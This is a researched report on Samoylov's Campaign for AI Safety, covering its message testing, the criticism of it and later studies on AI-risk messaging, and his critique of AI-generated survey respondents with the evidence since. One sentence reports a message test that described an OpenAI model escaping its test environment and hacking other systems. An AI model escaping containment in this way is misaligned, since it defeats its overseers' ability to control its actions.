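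The reasons people gave had also changed. The most common worry among the pessimists was now the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), followed by inaccurate answers, environmental harm, misinformation and job losses (14%). Extinction was not in the top five, although a quarter of Australians said there was a risk of it when Roy Morgan asked.

### Weiss-Blatt's criticism and the campaign's reply

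In October 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, attacked this kind of research in a two-part article called *The AI Panic Campaign*. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she argued that groups such as Samoylov's used surveys to find the wordings that best convinced people that AI would cause human extinction, then tailored them by age, gender and politics. For example, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. She argued that the groups inflated the threat in the media and then asked governments for severe restrictions. Weiss-Blatt considered this manipulation in the service of a fringe idea.

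The Campaign for AI Safety replied in its next update that Weiss-Blatt had made an "exposé" by cherry-picking screenshots from its website "for a contrived narrative about us", but it did not say what the screenshots left out. It added that, thanks to her, more people knew about its work, "even if ill-informed".

The reply is weak because Weiss-Blatt was right about the main fact. Samoylov had announced that he was looking for narratives to convince people of the need for a moratorium, and the phrase test scored wordings partly on how much they worried people. But the screenshots came from the campaign's own site, so the work was hardly secret. The campaign also published findings that did not help it, such as the poor reception of "God-like AI" and the finding that Americans' perception of existential risk had not risen.

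Whether the research was manipulative depends on what the campaign did with it. Samoylov believed that AI could cause human extinction, and finding clearer words for a sincere belief is ordinary advocacy. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic*, a guide on the EA Forum, recommends testing messages on their audience while avoiding manipulation. The weakness in Samoylov's method is that he measured agreement and concern but, as far as his summaries show, not understanding. "Superintelligent AI species" might win agreement by giving people the false impression that AI is a form of life, and it would still score well in this kind of test. In his commercial work on packaging claims, by contrast, the winning claim had to be true of the product.

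Tailoring by party raises a similar problem. Explaining one proposal in two ways would be harmless, but "dangerous AI" and "superintelligent AI" are different things. Scam software, for example, is dangerous without being superintelligent. If a campaigner wins over Republicans with the first phrase and Democrats with the second, the two groups may not have agreed to the same policy. There is no evidence that the campaign targeted voters by party, though Samoylov used the term "dangerous AI" when he called for a ban in the Roy Morgan release.

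Weiss-Blatt broadened her charge that December in *2023*, a review of the year in Techdirt. She described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that effective altruist organisations had funded with half a billion dollars since 2014. She didn't name Samoylov's campaign there, and the description hardly fits a group with so little money. The campaign also didn't manufacture much panic, judging by its own tracker.

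### Does the extinction message work?

Later research suggests that Samoylov was testing wordings for a message that moves few people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They did this for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

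The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which, like conjoint analysis, uses choices rather than ratings. This avoids a common problem with ratings, that people rate everything highly. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over, so each message came up three or four times per person. A simple score for a message is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of appearances. For example, a message that appears 1,000 times and gets 300 "most" picks and 200 "least" picks scores 0.1.

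Of the six themes, jobs scored highest overall, children second and existential risk lowest. The authors suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they haven't experienced. The abstract slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", since in the paper's own results it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

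MaxDiff measures only relative appeal, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. People who call a message compelling also may not go on to contact a politician. In the study's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the issue with political action, often seeing retraining as their own responsibility.

A British trial using a different method had a similar result. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all, according to the EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

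Switching to the stronger themes would have had a drawback for Samoylov, because people who worry about jobs or children have little reason to support an indefinite halt to capability research. Someone who worries about jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation, and someone who worries about children may want age limits on chatbots. A campaign can address this by starting with familiar harms and building up to larger ones. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an American test with that structure. The test began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raised the possibility that AI by itself could threaten humanity.

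### Ng's objection

The AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng (2026), in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, objects to choosing themes in this way. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he criticises organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large study by a British group, probably the Social Change Lab trial, and expects a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment because those tested well. Ng accepts that such harms deserve serious attention, but he fears that one-sided campaigns will lead to bad laws, as he believes exaggerated fears about nuclear power did. He asks whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whatever will sway the public at the time.

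By that standard, the Seismic study is more open to criticism than Samoylov's tests. Trippenbach and colleagues address much of their paper to people who fear catastrophe, writing that "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They then advise these readers to talk to the public about harms to jobs and children instead. They could reply that those harms are real too, but a listener would not learn what worries the speaker most.

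Samoylov mostly tested ways of saying what he believed, and the campaign spoke openly to the public about extinction and the moratorium. He came closest to the practice Ng describes when he commented on the Roy Morgan poll. There he argued from widespread worry about jobs and misuse to a ban that nobody had asked respondents about.

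## What does Samoylov argue about AI-generated survey answers, and what is known of their work since 2023?

In November 2023 Samoylov turned from public opinion about AI to whether AI can answer surveys in people's place. In *What academic reviewers should ask about synthetic market research data* (2023), he set out four questions for scholars judging papers on the subject. In March 2024 he published a longer and angrier article, *Synthetic respondents are the homoeopathy of market research* (2024), asking readers not to feed "the fake data cottage industry". Conjointly sells access to human respondents, so he was attacking a rival product. Others have since produced evidence relevant to most of his arguments.

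### How a language model fills in a survey

To create a synthetic respondent, the seller gives a language model a persona, such as a 45-year-old mother of three on a government allowance. Software then asks the model survey questions one at a time and specifies the format of each answer. In the answers GPT-3.5 generated for Samoylov's example, the respondent bought two loaves of bread a week and liked bread that was "Soft, fluffy, and slightly sweet". Changing the age, income or location creates another respondent, and a whole study takes minutes.

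Some sellers also fine-tune a model by training it further on people's answers to past surveys. Others build digital twins, each a persona based on one real person's earlier answers or other data, to predict how that person would answer new questions.

A model could write the final report without generating individual answers. Samoylov thinks sellers generate them anyway because clients can count and correlate them like real data, and because people learn at school to take internal consistency as a sign of quality.

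### The GPT-4 test

Samoylov argues that AI-generated survey answers are unreliable because they change for no good reason. To demonstrate this, he had GPT-4 play 300 people from three western US states, with random ages, sexes and social classes. Each gave a household income, a breakfast and a favourite type of toilet paper. He then ran the same 300 profiles with the persona reworded, for example from "You are 35 years old male. You live in the state of Washington" to "As a 35-year-old man from a low-class family in Washington". The two runs cost about $13 in total.

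| Answer | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mean household income | $111,348 | $272,014 |
| Median household income | $50,000 | $70,500 |
| Coffee at breakfast | 81% | 67% |
| Oatmeal at breakfast | 55% | 29% |
| Prefers soft bleached toilet paper | 92% | 66% |

These gaps are too large to be chance. With 300 answers per wording, random variation would rarely move the coffee figure by more than about seven points, and it moved by 14. The mean income is the least informative row because a few enormous answers can raise a mean sharply, and in the second run the mean was almost four times the median. The median rose by 41%, which is still a lot for a change of phrasing.

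Samoylov called this "test-retest unreliability", but he measured sensitivity to the prompt. A test-retest study gives the same questionnaire to the same people twice, and he never ran one wording twice. He also said that the two prompts contained the same information. They nearly did, but only the first told the model to answer "just like a survey respondent would", and "in Washington" could mean either the capital or the state.

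Despite these flaws, the test still counts against the method, because a real woman's breakfast does not depend on how a researcher describes her, and a client can't know which description to trust. But Samoylov didn't compare either run with real people, so his test can't show which was more accurate.

The test also used a single model, now several generations old. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found a similar weakness in newer models from the Mistral and Qwen families, many of them small. They took 50 ways of saying that a customer wants to buy sneakers, split them in half, and asked simulated shoppers whether they would be interested too. Both halves describe the same product, so a sound statistical test should find a preference between them only about 5% of the time. In some set-ups, standard tests found one more than 80% of the time. A phrase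 that puts off one simulated shopper tends to put off the others, so their answers are not independent.

Helm and Priebe recommend using many paraphrases of a prompt and treating each paraphrase, rather than each simulated shopper, as a unit of evidence. That largely answers Samoylov's first question for reviewers, whether a study's findings would survive a rewording of its prompts, but it doesn't settle which model to use. When the simulated shoppers chose between sneakers and boots, the size and even the direction of their preference varied between models of the same family.

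Detailed personas may not help much. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) compared two models' answers with those of Americans in the World Values Survey. Adding personas did not clearly improve the answers overall and often made them less accurate.

### What has the model already read?

Samoylov's argument about training data starts with a 2022 study that seems to contradict it. Peiyao Li and colleagues used language models to draw perceptual maps, charts that place brands close together if consumers see them as similar. The models' map of car brands looked remarkably like one drawn from a survey of real people.

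Samoylov's explanation was that the models' training data probably included Americans' ratings of those brands. He could not confirm this because OpenAI keeps that data secret. If he was right, the models were repeating old research, whereas companies mostly pay for research on questions that nobody has studied. He compared using the models to consulting a secretive "Grandma Lupicia", who may know a country well, but if she won't reveal her sources, her clients can't tell where her knowledge stops.

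His team tried to repeat the study on other subjects. The synthetic data matched human surveys reasonably well for rugby teams, where geography explains much of how people see them, but not for Australian café chains. For the cafés, the team compared maps from GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo with one from real data and two that colleagues drew from their own judgement. The models separated high-end cafés from fast food but placed individual brands quite differently from real customers. Samoylov invited readers to guess which map was real, but did not score how closely each one matched. He called the evidence "mixed", which is a fairer description of it than his title.

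The survey firm Verasight has since made much larger comparisons. It sells human respondents, so it has the same commercial interest as Conjointly, but it publishes its prompts and errors in detail. In *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, Morris and Leff (2025) surveyed 1,519 American adults about coffee, then had GPT-5 answer as each of them. The synthetic percentages were off by 19.8 points on average. Among the real respondents, 56% drank coffee at least once a day and 17% never did, compared with 91% and zero in the synthetic sample.

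The result on new products matters most for Samoylov's argument. Morris and Leff described six invented autumn drinks and asked people which they would most like to buy. Real people were divided, with four of the drinks within three points of each other. In the synthetic sample, 66% chose "Autumn Ember", a smoky pumpkin latte, which would have misled a coffee chain into expecting a clear favourite.

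AI-generated survey answers are more accurate on politics than on some other topics. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 52 questions and found an average error of 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. Even on politics, the answers can be inaccurate when the question is unfamiliar. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) compared real and AI-generated answers about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Among real respondents, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% didn't know. In the model's answers, 59% favoured limiting them and nobody was unsure.

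Verasight then built the best simulated poll it could, drawing 1,000 profiles from census records and estimating their political attitudes from about 15,000 real interviews. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that the average error over 16 questions fell to 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress, about what a real poll of that size would give, but 12.8 points on how much people had heard about a US strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training ended.

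More simulated people did not help. Going from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. Roughly speaking,

total error² = bias² + sampling error²

and a bigger sample shrinks only the sampling error. Newer models didn't reliably help either, so GPT-4's age is not a strong reason to dismiss Samoylov's worry.

One version of his explanation looks doubtful, though. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer as real Lithuanian employees. The models could recite at most 4.7% of the questionnaire's items word for word, and those that recited more did not imitate people better. The broader version fits the evidence well, because models do best on subjects that people have already discussed and polled at length.

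### Would you ask the grandmother?

The objection Samoylov considers most important is that synthetic surveys sample the wrong population. A baby-food company surveys mothers rather than asking grandmothers what they think young mothers want, even though some grandmothers would guess well. Samoylov argues that, similarly, nobody should rely on a language model's account of customers unless they would trust the model to shop as a customer would.

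This is the weakest of his arguments about accuracy. Some election forecasting models predict votes well without being voters. If a company compared grandmothers' guesses with mothers' answers for years and found them close, it could sensibly use the guesses. The argument does show that a synthetic survey is a forecast and that sellers should label it as one. Morris and colleagues reach the same conclusion, calling synthetic samples predictions rather than measurements.

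Compared with other forecasting methods, language models do less well than their fluency suggests. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored how closely synthetic answers reproduced the patterns in human ones, such as which answers go together. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that doesn't process language, scored 0.82 after the researchers fitted it to other employees' answers. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89.

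The comparison with homoeopathy therefore goes too far, because a language model contains some information about people, while a homoeopathic remedy contains no active ingredient. But the model's good and bad answers look equally convincing, which is a problem for buyers.

### Consent

One of Samoylov's two complaints about consent concerns sellers who fine-tune models on old surveys. He thinks it unlikely that the original respondents agreed to this. He also points out that if one of them asked a company to delete their data, the company might be legally required to delete the whole model.

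In his questions for reviewers, Samoylov also wrote that millions of people whose posts on sites such as Reddit went into language models had become research participants without knowing it, in violation of the Nuremberg Code. That comparison is strained because judges wrote the code in 1947 for experiments on human beings, and nobody experimented on the people who posted. Asking for permission is easier to defend. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) also argues for explicit opt-in consent to AI training, mainly on copyright grounds.

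The second complaint would apply even if synthetic answers were perfect. But it also applies to nearly every other use of a language model, including those Samoylov accepts and probably the AI summaries in Conjointly's product. He could reply that only a synthetic survey passes off other people's words as research data.

He has made a similar argument about artists. In a forum comment about image generators, he apparently conceded that creators would get little from a share of AI companies' revenue at current prices. He thought payouts "may be meaningful" if companies first had to seek creators' consent and creators could choose to bargain individually or collectively.

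### Mixing real and synthetic answers

Samoylov wrote mainly about synthetic answers as a replacement for real ones. The better results since then come from combining the two. *Large Language Models for Market Research*, a paper in the journal Marketing Science, proposes a statistical technique for conjoint analysis, the method on which he built his firm. The technique merges a model's choices with those of real people instead of treating them as interchangeable. In a study of preferences for COVID-19 vaccines, it saved between 24.9% and 79.8% of the data and cost. If a typical Conjointly study of 300 people could save as much, it would need between about 60 and 225. Simply replacing human answers with the model's saved nothing, because the model's answers were biased. OpenAI helped to fund the research, though that last finding is unfavourable to its products.

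The consultancy Bain makes the bolder claim that its digital twins reproduced about 90% of the key outcomes of an earlier conjoint study. It built the twins for a consumer technology company from customers' past data, excluding that study, and then gave them the study's tasks. The 90% figure came from using Google's Gemini 3.0 and a sample of 1,500. Bain sells advice on building such systems, and it employed Samoylov before he founded Conjointly.

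This is the best evidence against him, but it comes from one unnamed client, and outsiders can't check the data. Bain's comparison included the average importance of each feature, and averages can match even when the model gets individual customers wrong. Verasight's coffee study does support the general idea. When Morris and Leff added each person's coffee habits to the persona, the error on the invented drinks fell from 18 points to 11. (They call this a 50% cut, but it is 39%.)

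Bain also makes a fair point that human surveys suffer from fraud, bots and bored respondents, and that people don't always do what they tell a researcher they will. A synthetic answer that differs from a survey answer is therefore not always further from what people would buy. Still, Bain advises clients to add synthetic customers to their existing research rather than replace it. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), an academic paper that presents a survey generator, is stricter and warns that the generator's output must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

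### The uses he accepts

Samoylov does think language models are fine for testing a questionnaire before real people see it and for early brainstorming. He says the testing needs only a "scrappy" script costing a few hundred dollars, and ChatGPT will do for the brainstorming. In a later version of the article, Research World's *The allure of synthetic respondents* (2024), he added testing app and website designs. His example was a Commonwealth Bank of Australia project that pre-tests messages on simulated customers but still collects feedback from real ones.

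His last category is research that nobody intends to use. He writes that managers sometimes commission a project just to have one, and that fake data is then as good a way as any to waste the money.

The list is close to what the evidence supports, but it leaves out the mixed methods. In Research World he asked sellers to explain exactly how they blended surveys, statistics and reports into their data, and why a client shouldn't just use the originals. One answer, from the Marketing Science paper, is that with the right statistics, a small human sample plus a model can be more accurate than the sample alone.

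He also asked whether the industry should let "just about anyone" join. The industry has since moved further towards using synthetic respondents. In July 2026 the Insights Association, a trade body that Conjointly belongs to, ran its *Simulating Humans Webinar Series* (2026), promising to cut through the hype but also to teach members to apply synthetic respondents "with confidence".

### Activity since 2023

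The homoeopathy article, which Research World ran in three parts in May 2024, is Samoylov's latest known writing on AI. Conjointly called him "Director" in 2024 but now calls him only its founder, so it is unclear whether he still runs the firm day to day.

In these articles, Samoylov criticizes AI developers for secrecy, the use of copyrighted texts without permission, and the low pay of workers who rate the models' answers. He doesn't mention extinction or a moratorium, but the articles are about market research, so the omission doesn't suggest that he had changed his mind about the larger danger.

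Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, lists a $5,000 donation from Samoylov to the tenth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on AI safety research. The exact date is unclear, but the donation was more than a year old by August 2025.

The campaign's last dated public activity is its update of 31 October 2023. No announcement of its closure is known, nor any later statement by Samoylov renewing or withdrawing its demands. Others in Australia have kept asking for a pause. PauseAI's list of its Australian branch's work up to April 2026 doesn't mention Samoylov or his campaign, though it covers only PauseAI's own activities. In December 2025 the industry minister responded to the branch's petition, declining to commit to mandatory safety evaluations or to promote a pause treaty, and pointing to voluntary measures instead.
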